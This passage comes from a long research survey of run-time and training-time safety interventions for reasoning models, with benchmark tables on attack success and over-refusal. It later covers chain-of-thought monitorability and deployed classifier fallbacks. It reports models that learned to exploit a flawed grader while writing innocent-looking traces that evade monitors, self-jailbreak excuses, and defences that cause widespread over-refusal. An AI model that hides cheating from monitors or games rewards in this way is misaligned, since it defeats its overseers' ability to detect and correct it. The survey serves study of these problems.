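|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 71.6% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Thinking Intervention | 10.1% | 66.5% | 15.7% | 66.5% |
| SafePath | 17.8% | 66.3% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| ReasoningGuard | 4.6% | 67.5% | 5.7% | 68.1% |

SafePath lowered accuracy by five to six points here, compared with less than one point in Jeung and colleagues' results for the same two models. Small samples may account for some of the difference. The AdvBench set had 50 requests, so each answer changed the result by two points. ReasoningGuard lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.9% to 84.5%, a drop that isn't apparent from its average.

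Its gains were also smaller on newer models. On SORRY-Bench, a broad set of harmful requests, ReasoningGuard cut compliance from 29.5% to 22.7% with Phi-4-Reasoning and from 52.3% to 36.4% with QwQ-32B. SafePath raised compliance from 27.3% to 45.5% with a 4B Qwen3 model.

The position of the reminder strongly affected how the model handled harmless requests. The Llama model's final answers scored 0.56 out of 1 on XSTest when the same reminder came at the start of the trace, compared with 0.81 at the attention sink and 0.84 after the first sentence. But with the reminder after the first sentence, the model still complied with 45% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 16% at the sink. Wu and colleagues found that inserting text at the start did much less damage, probably because they used a description of the model, not a question about whether it should answer.

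SafeRemind, from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, can act at any point in the trace. At the end of each line, it computes the entropy of the next token:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_v is the probability the model assigns to it. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one token. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. If the entropy is below 0.5, SafeRemind inserts a question about whether the request is harmful. By default it does this at most once per trace.

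Kim and colleagues chose low entropy as the trigger because they read a fall in entropy as the moment when the model commits to a course, whether safe or unsafe. Their evidence is that average entropy was 1.30 just before sentences in which a model questioned itself, and between 1.45 and 1.55 before other kinds of sentence. A simpler explanation is that self-questioning sentences often open with a stock word like "Wait", which is easy to predict. Low entropy is also not a signal of harm, since the next word is just as predictable in harmless text such as the middle of a long division.

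On JailbreakBench, the method still raised the share of answers that the Llama Guard 3 classifier labelled safe from 53% to 90% for the distilled 7B Qwen model and from 67% to 98% for the Llama model. The Qwen model's accuracy fell by about two points on both MATH-500 and GPQA.

However, its refusals of innocent XSTest requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. Inserting the question in every trace made all the JailbreakBench answers safe, but raised these refusals to 31.6% and cut MATH-500 accuracy to 79.6%. Waiting for low entropy therefore limited the damage but gave less protection. Allowing up to four insertions raised the safe share to 97% and refusals of innocent requests to 24.4%.

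### Checking for harm and going back

Progressive self-reflection (PSR) comes closest to a true circuit breaker, because it acts only when the model has judged the text harmful. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) pause the model every 32 tokens and ask it to call the text so far harmless or harmful. They add the question to a copy of the text, so it never appears in the response. If "harmful" is more probable than "harmless" as the next word, the software deletes everything since the last check that passed, and the model generates again from there.

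The original tests used ordinary chat models without reasoning traces. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, checking to the end of the response cut the share of harmful answers from 77.5% to 5.9% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single check cut the Llama model's share to 11.1%. Scores for summaries, school mathematics and exam questions hardly changed.

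Every check takes time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the prompt and first tokens how many checks each request needs. On one test with the Llama model, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with this method, compared with 10% with one fixed check, and running time was about a sixth lower.

PSR can catch only what the model recognises as harmful. On requests disguised as language games, it reduced the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 89% to 46%, but the Qwen model's only from 96% to 85%. Reasoning traces pose another problem for the check, because a careful discussion of a harmful request can look harmful too.

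### An independent comparison

Ri and colleagues tested PSR, SafeRemind and untrained SafePath on the four reasoning models and full sets of harmful and harmless prompts used in their other experiments. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
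| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

No method reduced both attack success and over-refusal on any model. On Olmo, SafePath cut attack success by 40 points but made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts. On Phi, all three methods raised over-refusal by about twice as many points as they lowered attack success.

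PSR changed almost nothing on Qwen3-8B. The over-refusal rate didn't change either, so the check probably almost never judged the text harmful. Ri and colleagues' adaptation of PSR may have contributed, because it allowed at most four rounds of checking per prompt, and only inside the trace. If a round means one check, as in the original method, the checks covered only the first 128 tokens of a trace that could run to 16,384. But these limits can't fully explain the result, because they also applied to Olmo, where PSR had a large effect.

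Three very different methods also gave nearly identical results on Phi, which is odd. The model may have a single cautious mode that any of them can trigger. Or part of the change could come from something the three re-implementations share, such as how they start and resume a trace. Inserting a neutral sentence as a control would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Why the original results look better

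The original papers used easier harmful prompts. SafePath, ReasoningGuard and SafeRemind were tested on distilled models with weak protection, mostly against plain requests from sets such as AdvBench, along with some attacks. A reminder can easily be enough when a request is obviously harmful and the model merely fails to act on that fact. Ri and colleagues chose WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about public safety, because the models already refused so many of the standard prompts that a defence could show little improvement. Without any defence, Qwen3-8B complied with 12% of AdvBench requests but 86% of WildJailbreak and 91% of FORTRESS. Jailbreak prompts often disguise their purpose, and asking the model whether a request is harmful helps less when the disguise makes "no" a plausible answer.

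Some of the original attacks were also weak. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the undefended model gave a higher share of safe answers under three of the four attacks than it did in response to plain requests.

The harmless prompts were easier as well. Mathematics and exam questions test whether an intervention damages reasoning, but few of them give a model reason to refuse. XSTest is more relevant, but current models do well on it. gpt-oss-20b refused 8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 58% in the hard part of OR-Bench, one of the sets Ri and colleagues used. An intervention could therefore barely increase refusals on XSTest but increase them substantially on OR-Bench.

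The choice of measure can also hide unnecessary refusals. Kim and colleagues scored answers mainly by whether Llama Guard judged them safe, and a refusal always counts as safe. With SafeRemind, the model's safety score on innocent XSTest requests rose from 98.8% to 99.6%, but it also refused four times as many of them.

Ri and colleagues' comparison didn't reproduce SafeRemind exactly. It triggered the reminder wherever entropy fell well below its average over the last ten tokens, and allowed three insertions instead of one. Extra insertions raised over-refusal in the original tests, so the default version might have done somewhat better on harmless prompts and worse on harmful ones. The comparison used essentially the original version of SafePath, so its SafePath results are the most reliable of the three.

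### Do reminders do more than add refusals?

Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly push models towards refusal. On their account, the model continues a trace that now opens with, or contains, a warning against complying, and is therefore likely to refuse, rather than using the inserted text to think the request through. This fits their finding that refusal is usually predictable from the first token. When they repeated their count of stance switches with SafePath, Olmo's switches fell from 1.43 to 0.56 per trace, and those with a significant effect on the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03.

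The fall in switches is weaker evidence than the refusal rates, because a model that reasons about the reminder, identifies the request as harmful and refuses at once would also switch less. Most switches also had no effect on the outcome.

The refusal rates partly support the methods. Without SafePath, Olmo refused 29% of harmful prompts and 21% of harmless ones, a gap of 8 points. With it, the gap was 20 points, and on Qwen3-8B it grew from 7 to 18. On both models, the reminder therefore raised the refusal rate more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A model that refuses very little can widen the gap just by becoming more cautious about everything, so a wider gap doesn't prove better judgement. On gpt-oss-20b the gap stayed at 29 points. On Phi it fell from 14 points to minus 4, so with the reminder the model refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

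Counting only refusals and compliance may also miss a benefit. With SafeRemind, Llama Guard 3 classified 96.5% of the distilled Qwen model's answers to harmful XSTest requests as safe, but only 64.5% contained a typical refusal phrase. Some of the answers without such a phrase may have been refusals in unusual words, and some may have given safe information or advice. In the case of the man and his girlfriend, an answer that declines to help with the tracking and talks about his worry would be better than a bare refusal, but a vote on whether the model refused could count it as either a refusal or compliance.

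SafePath and SafeRemind add a reminder whether or not harm has been detected, so their results show what a reminder does when harmless requests receive it too. A circuit breaker could insert the same sentence only after a detector trips. Suppose the detector trips on 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, and SafePath's average effect on Olmo applies to those prompts alone. Attack success would then be about 35%, compared with 31% when every prompt gets the reminder, and over-refusal would be about 24% instead of 49%. The real figures would probably be worse, because the harmless prompts that trip a detector are likely to be the ones that a reminder turns into refusals. The reminder would also often come later in the trace, where Wu and colleagues found insertions less effective.

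## Can a model be trained to stop or correct its own reasoning?

Reminders, forced endings and deletions all depend on software outside the model. A developer can instead train the model to interrupt itself. Representation rerouting is also a training method, but it only disrupts harmful output, whereas other methods teach the model what to write once it has started to go wrong.

### A token that takes the answer back

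Zhang, Chi and colleagues, in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (September 2024), added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model generates this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context during the second attempt, whereas PSR deletes the failed passage before trying again. They tested ordinary chat models without reasoning traces.

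The training data consist of prompts x, each with a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. A safety classifier checks random openings of the unsafe response until it finds one, u, that is already unsafe. With R as the reset token, the first stage of training minimises

L = −log p(R, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening u, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. Neither term makes u more likely, because u appears only as context.

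The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, reset, safe response | The full unsafe response | Reset when the text is unsafe |
| Safe response | Safe opening, reset, unsafe response | Leave safe text alone |

After the first stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 harmful test prompts, compared with 49.9% after the second stage. The next table compares the final models with versions trained on the same data without resets.

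| Share of prompts with an unsafe response | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary → backtracking | Llama-3-8B, ordinary → backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Always picking the likeliest token | 10.8% → 6.1% | 5.2% → 1.5% |
| One random sample | 25.2% → 7.6% | 14.4% → 2.8% |
| At least one unsafe response in ten samples | over 80% → 39% | 66% → 16% |

On MT-Bench, the Llama model's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and the Gemma model's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

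The Llama model reset on half of the prompts. The ordinary version answered only one in twenty unsafely, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. The second kind of training pair may be partly responsible. The rejected response in these pairs ends unsafely, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention pairs in which a needless reset leads to another safe answer, but they did not try them.

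A needless reset delays the answer. On the harmful prompts, the first useful word arrived about a second later on average, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset. Unlike rerouting, backtracking has a threshold that an operator can adjust, making resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay at a similar level of safety, while subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses.

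The method works especially well against attacks that exploit shallow safety training by supplying the first words of a compliant answer. The Llama model reset in 98.9% of these attacks, and their success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. The strongest attack in the tests still succeeded 37% of the time.

A full reset is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) introduced BSAFE, which trains a model to go back to any point and replace only the faulty passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model generates one token to identify the type of violation and another to specify how far to go back. Both methods let an operator adjust how readily the model backtracks for each category of harm.

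### Correcting the step where a trace goes wrong

A reset is less suited to a reasoning trace, because the early reasoning in a self-jailbreak is often right. Chain-of-Guardrail (Mao et al., October 2025) is designed to keep that reasoning and correct the step where the model overrides its own judgement.

The original model writes a trace for a harmful request. An automated judge then divides the trace into three stages: risk awareness (noting possible harm), risk analysis (weighing that harm) and response strategy (deciding what to do). A classifier checks whether the trace contains a self-jailbreak and, if so, which type. The method therefore locates a stage of the trace, not an exact sentence. Gemini 3 Pro judged the division correct for 90.4% of 2,000 traces, and most disputes were about where analysis ends and strategy begins.

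The model then repairs its own trace, guided by the type of self-jailbreak. Safety Recomposition rewrites the analysis and the strategy. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole trace and adds a self-check at the end. In the invented case of the man and his girlfriend, the model excuses him in the third and last sentence of its trace and considers explaining hidden apps. The two variants might repair the trace as follows.

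| Variant | Repaired trace |
|---|---|
| Safety Recomposition | The first two sentences, then: "Even if he is worried, she hasn't agreed to this. I'll decline and suggest how to raise it with her." |
| Safety Backtrack | All three sentences, then: "I treated a worry he never mentioned as permission. I shouldn't explain hidden apps." |

Finally, the model writes a safe answer from the repaired trace, and the developer fine-tunes it on the result. With Safety Backtrack, the training loss covers only the self-check and the answer, so the model has the bad reasoning in its context but doesn't learn to imitate it. When Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the full trace instead, its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 22.4%, compared with 8.0% under the restricted loss. Backtracking also leaves unsafe openings out of the loss.

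They compared both variants with several earlier training methods, including STAR-1 and SafeKey. Each cell below gives the average harm score on five safety tests, followed by the average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and coding.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 / 81.3 | 36.3 / 83.6 | 39.8 / 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 16.2 / 79.6 | 17.4 / 79.6 | 14.9 / 77.0 |
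| SafeKey | 9.4 / 73.5 | 8.1 / 75.2 | 9.6 / 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.5 / 80.8 | 8.7 / 83.3 | 9.9 / 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.5 / 79.9 | 8.0 / 83.2 | 6.1 / 84.9 |

Models trained with Chain-of-Guardrail were about as safe as those trained with SafeKey and lost much less reasoning ability. A likely reason is that the models wrote their own training traces, so training changed their style very little. On competition mathematics, the original 32B model checked its work, set subgoals or showed similar habits an average of 1.59 times per problem. The average was 1.56 or 1.62 after Chain-of-Guardrail, depending on the variant, and 1.41 after STAR-1.

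Mao and colleagues built their training traces from 15,000 harmful requests, but the tests leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that had learned to refuse anything suspicious could therefore have earned the same scores.

Training a model to refuse plainly harmful requests may take far less data. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the roughly 1,000 mathematics, science and puzzle examples used to train s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning performance. So few examples could hardly teach a model what harm is, but these models could already recognise it. Many of the retrained model's safe answers still followed reasoning traces that contained excuses, so the training seems to have changed what the model did after an excuse more than how often it made one.

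### Six training methods on the same models

Ri and colleagues trained four reasoning models with each of six methods, then tested them on the same hard prompts, both harmful and harmless, that they had used to test inserted reminders. The table covers three of the models, and each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Method | What the training does | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
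|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | Fine-tunes on 1,000 traces that reason from safety policies | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | Builds on STAR-1 and strengthens the sentence where a trace turns towards safety | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | Fine-tunes on traces with an explicit step that assesses harm | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
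| ThinkSafe | Steers the model towards refusal, then trains it on its own safe traces | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | Rewards an amount of safety analysis that matches the risk | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | Teaches structured safety reasoning, then preferences among the model's own traces | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

No method in the table lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any model. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, all six methods raised over-refusal. ThinkSafe's results on Qwen3-8B are typical of the stronger ones. It cut attack success from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%.

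As with reminders, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts is more informative than either rate alone. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe widened the gap from 7 points to about 25, and RAPO widened it to 30, so neither simply taught the model to refuse everything. STAIR cut the gap to 1 point. ThinkSafe also kept or widened the gap on the other two models in the table, making it the most consistent of the six methods there.

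STAR-1 raised attack success on gpt-oss-20b from 26.5% to 71.7%. Over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%, so the model had become more compliant with harmful and harmless requests alike. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies, and fine-tuning on reasoning traces from other sources may have overwritten that training. SafeKey and R1-ACT, which also use outside traces, raised attack success on this model too, while ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own traces, lowered it.

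The way Ri and colleagues ran the comparison may explain some of the poor results. They kept each method's original settings for all four models instead of tuning them. They also had to adapt RAPO to the trace formats of Phi and gpt-oss, the two models on which it did worst.

SafeKey had lower harm scores than STAR-1 when Mao and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-8B, but a higher attack success rate in this comparison. The untrained model's results on WildJailbreak alone also differ widely, at 38.8% and 85.7%, probably because one team looked for harmful content and the other counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. Nobody has yet tested Chain-of-Guardrail in the harder comparison.

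Training didn't make the traces more deliberative either. ThinkSafe, STAIR, STAR-1 and SafeKey all reduced the number of changes of stance. ThinkSafe and STAIR also reduced the number that affected the answer, and left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before. STAR-1 and SafeKey kept that number roughly the same and made the outcome harder to predict at the start, lowering AUROC by about 0.11.

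### How training can hide the evidence

Because RAPO rewards the content of the trace, a model can lower a penalty by leaving out the text that reveals a behaviour instead of changing the behaviour. Rewarding the final answer mostly avoids this risk.

Suppose passing a task earns 1 point and a trace that a monitor flags loses 1. An honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average. Cheating earns 0 if the trace reveals it and 1 if the trace looks innocent, so training rewards cheating with an innocent-looking trace. In the tracking case, a model rewarded for pleasing users and penalised for mentioning hidden apps in its trace might write "He needs help setting up a phone" there, then explain hidden apps in its answer.

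The best-known evidence comes from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2025 monitored reasoning traces for misbehaviour in coding tasks and warned that training against such a monitor can make a model obscure its reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built on that work in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. In one experiment, they trained a 7B Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, with the marking deliberately flawed to accept any negative number as correct. A second language model checked the traces for cheating, and its verdict counted towards the reward. The Qwen model learned to write genuine-looking working and then exploit the flaw anyway. Anwar and colleagues also found that traces can become misleading even when training puts no pressure on them.

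Their remedy rewards traces that carry information about the output. For an output o, a prompt x and its trace z, the score is

Î = log p(o | x, z) − log [(1/n) Σ_k p(o | x, z_k)]

where z₁ to z_n are traces the model wrote for the same prompt, 16 in these experiments. If a negative answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average over all the traces, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after any of them, the score is 0, because the trace says nothing about what the model will do. Adding this score to the reward reduced both the deception and the cheating. It can't guarantee a readable trace, since a model could in principle encode the information in a form that only it can use.

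The same approach can partly repair a model that has already learned to hide its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that wrote code to pass the visible tests, often failed hidden ones, and concealed this in its trace. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After further training with a version of the information score, it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead raised detection only to 3.9%.

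Training a model to shorten its reasoning can have a milder effect. When Anwar and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, a judge's rating of the completeness and clarity of its reasoning traces fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

### How readable traces remain

Large developers generally try to keep reasoning traces, or chains of thought (CoT), out of the reward, but they sometimes fail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the trace to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

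OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, and its tests found no clear loss of readability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts that conclusion and estimates that the tests remove about 80% of the added concern. The tests could still have missed a rare but important change. Suppose a model had mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected traces, and the grader had penalised only those. The model could have learned to stop mentioning it without visibly changing its general monitorability score.

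Keeping graders away from the trace doesn't fully protect it. Redwood Research points out that rewards for the final answer can also change the trace, and that a new model can pick up misleading habits when it trains on an older model's output. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses that Claude's traces reveal less than those of OpenAI's models mainly because of this kind of spillover rather than the accidents.

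Evidence from late 2025 suggests that the traces of frontier models are still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes most of these models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that could read the trace did far better than those limited to actions and outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that changes in training methods, data or scale could erode this. Reassuringly, models are poor at controlling what they write in their traces, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

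### When a trip becomes a training signal

A circuit breaker that trips at run time doesn't change the weights, so the model can't learn from the trip. The detector becomes a training signal once its output affects which weights the developer ends up with. This is obvious when a developer penalizes each trip during training, but it also happens when a tripped episode counts as a failure, or when a developer tries several versions of a model and keeps the one that trips least.

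Filtering the training data can have the same effect. Suppose 100 sampled responses are harmful, and 20 of them follow reasoning traces that show no sign of harm. A detector that reads only the traces removes the other 80. If the developer trains on the rest, every harmful answer in the training data follows a trace that looks harmless.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes using both interruption and training. During training runs with tools, detectors read the model's hidden states at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Separately, OpenAI is changing its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour. A pause doesn't train the model by itself, but it would if the interrupted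 episodes earned a low reward.

The two versions of Chain-of-Guardrail also differ in how they treat the excuse. Safety Recomposition trains the model on traces without it, so a run-time detector that looks for excuses may later find fewer. The repaired traces end in safe answers, so the model should give safer answers as it makes fewer excuses, but Mao and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining harmful answers became harder to detect. Safety Backtrack doesn't directly train the model to drop the excuse, because the loss ignores that part of the trace.

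The safest arrangement is to reward good final answers and use the trace detector only at run time. If a developer does include the trace in the reward, it is safer to reward traces that lead the monitor to an accurate verdict than traces the monitor judges clean. Anwar and colleagues tried this by giving a trace 1 point when the monitor reached the right verdict and subtracting 1 when it didn't, so a trace that openly described cheating gained a point. This method needs a reliable record of which outputs were bad, which developers rarely have for kinds of harm they haven't anticipated.

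## How do deployed systems interrupt or redirect their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe monitoring circuit breakers, but not every refusal comes from a circuit breaker. According to Anthropic, developers who use Claude through its API can get three kinds of refusal. A streaming classifier, which acts as a circuit breaker, may end the response. The other two kinds don't involve a circuit breaker. The model may decline in ordinary text because it was trained to, or the API may reject an invalid input with an error code.

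### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Fable is open to everyone and has extra classifiers, while vetted organisations get Mythos with some of those classifiers removed. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic argued that this is far better for the user than an outright refusal. The fallback also makes a low threshold for flagging requests easier to tolerate, and Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low to release the model sooner.

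The table combines the launch announcement with later changes, including those described in Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Topic | Requests that trip the classifier | Model that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests at launch; since August, mainly work with both good and harmful uses, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August |
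| Distillation | Attempts to extract Fable's abilities, for instance to train a competing model | Opus 4.8 at launch |
| Frontier model development | A narrow set of tasks, such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips | An Opus model |

The hypothetical man's request for help tracking his girlfriend fits none of these topics. Anthropic has a further category for other breaches of its usage policy, but the model's refusal training would probably lead it to refuse first.

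In effect, the public gets one of two models, depending on the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, tested Fable with the fallback on and still placed it four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*. A general index contains little virology or hacking, so it would barely reflect weaker performance in those fields.

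Because the classifiers are separate from the model's weights, Anthropic can remove one safeguard for one group of customers. At launch, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. With representation rerouting, Anthropic would have to train a separate model for each group.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that act during an interaction, when a user asks for a harmful task or the model produces harmful output. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers the same way. As on Opus 5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

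These documents don't specify whether Fable's classifiers read the reasoning trace, but two details suggest they might. Anthropic's instructions to developers cover responses in which reasoning comes before the handover to another model, so a classifier can trigger after the trace has begun. Cunningham and colleagues also built a probe that scores every token Claude writes, which would include the trace if Fable uses a similar probe.

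### What the user sees

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the system automatically reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back.

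Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can rewrite the message or send it to a less capable model. Opus, the second model, has its own safety systems and may block the request too.

### What a developer's program receives

The programming interface falls back automatically only if the developer asks it to. Otherwise, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, the program receives the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The content is empty if the classifier triggers before the model has produced anything. If it triggers later, the program may already have part of an answer, which Anthropic advises the developer to discard.

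A developer can set up a fallback by letting Anthropic choose the model for each category of refusal, or by naming up to three models to try in order. The response then contains a marker recording which model declined, which one took over and the category of the refusal. The second model's input depends on when the classifier trips and whether the program receives the answer as a stream or all at once.

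| Classifier trips | Answer arrives as a stream | Answer arrives all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The program waits longer, then gets the second model's answer | The same |
| Partway through the answer | The first model's text stays, and the second model continues from it | The system drops the first model's text, and the second model starts afresh |

In the streaming case, the second model receives the first model's visible text but not its reasoning, so any excuse in that reasoning can't directly influence the continuation. The visible text can still cause problems, because Qi and colleagues found that a model given the opening of a harmful answer often continues it. Opus is in a similar position when it continues a half-written Fable answer, although its own safeguards and lower ability limit the damage. Starting afresh avoids the problem, but a system can't do that cleanly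 once the user has read the first half.

After a fallback, the system records which model served the conversation and, for about an hour, sends later requests directly to that model. Otherwise, every new turn would send the flagged passage back to Fable, and the customer would wait for an attempt that would almost certainly fail. The system stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the conversation rather than its text.

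Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For example, when a request is refused because it asks the model to copy its internal reasoning into its answer, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt. Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category, in biology and in frontier model development, even when the model has produced no output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. A fallback can also fail because the second model is overloaded, in which case the program gets the original refusal, perhaps with the name of a model to try directly.

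Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in its later releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, both describe a public model with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The November announcement also mentions recently expanded programmes that let organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity apply for Mythos. Two weeks later, the developer documentation still listed only Fable 5 and 5.1 by number. Fable 5.2 probably hands over flagged requests in the same way, but the documentation doesn't confirm it.

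### The safeguards that Anthropic first hid

The first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that Anthropic would make Fable less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Fable would not fall back to another model for these requests. Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness by changing the prompt, by adding steering vectors, which shift the hidden states in a chosen direction, or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights much like the adapters used in rerouting. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

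All three are forms of redirection, and they would have given the user a worse answer that looked like Fable's best. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up rivals who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected to a model that secretly gives worse replies just to slow down research that could conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many researchers were angry too. Anthropic gave way, and by 11 June, two days after the launch, it had replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible fallback to Opus and revised the system card.

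Anthropic presented the choice as a trade-off. People can probe a visible safeguard, whereas a hidden one can be narrower but leaves users misinformed.

The argument about probing is sound, but only up to a point. An attacker who is notified whenever a safeguard triggers can keep rewording the request to find the threshold. To guard against that, the developer has to set the threshold well below anything dangerous, which blocks more harmless requests. An attacker who sees only a mediocre answer can't easily tell whether a safeguard triggered or the model is bad at the task, so the developer can leave a smaller safety margin.

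But a hidden safeguard can harm people who have done nothing wrong. An engineer might spend days following poor advice, believing it was the best the model could give, and a researcher comparing models might publish a score without knowing that the safeguard had affected it. Users also can't report a mistake they can't see. Anthropic asks customers to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its classifiers, but users would send almost no such reports about a hidden safeguard. Its errors could therefore last much longer, even if it made fewer of them at first.

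Anthropic had also made its cybersecurity and biology classifiers visible from the start, although attackers have at least as much reason to probe them. This weakens the argument that secrecy was necessary in the case of frontier model development, though a company might reasonably accept a much wider margin around bioweapons than around ordinary machine learning.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November 2026, divides the company's precautions into those for research, internal use and public release. It lists blocking safeguards alongside alignment training, monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment).

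OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes how blocking works for biology. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model compares the generated response with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. This is a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues tested, except that its first stage sorts by topic instead of estimating harm. OpenAI describes the second stage as judging the response, so it is unclear whether that stage also reads the reasoning trace.

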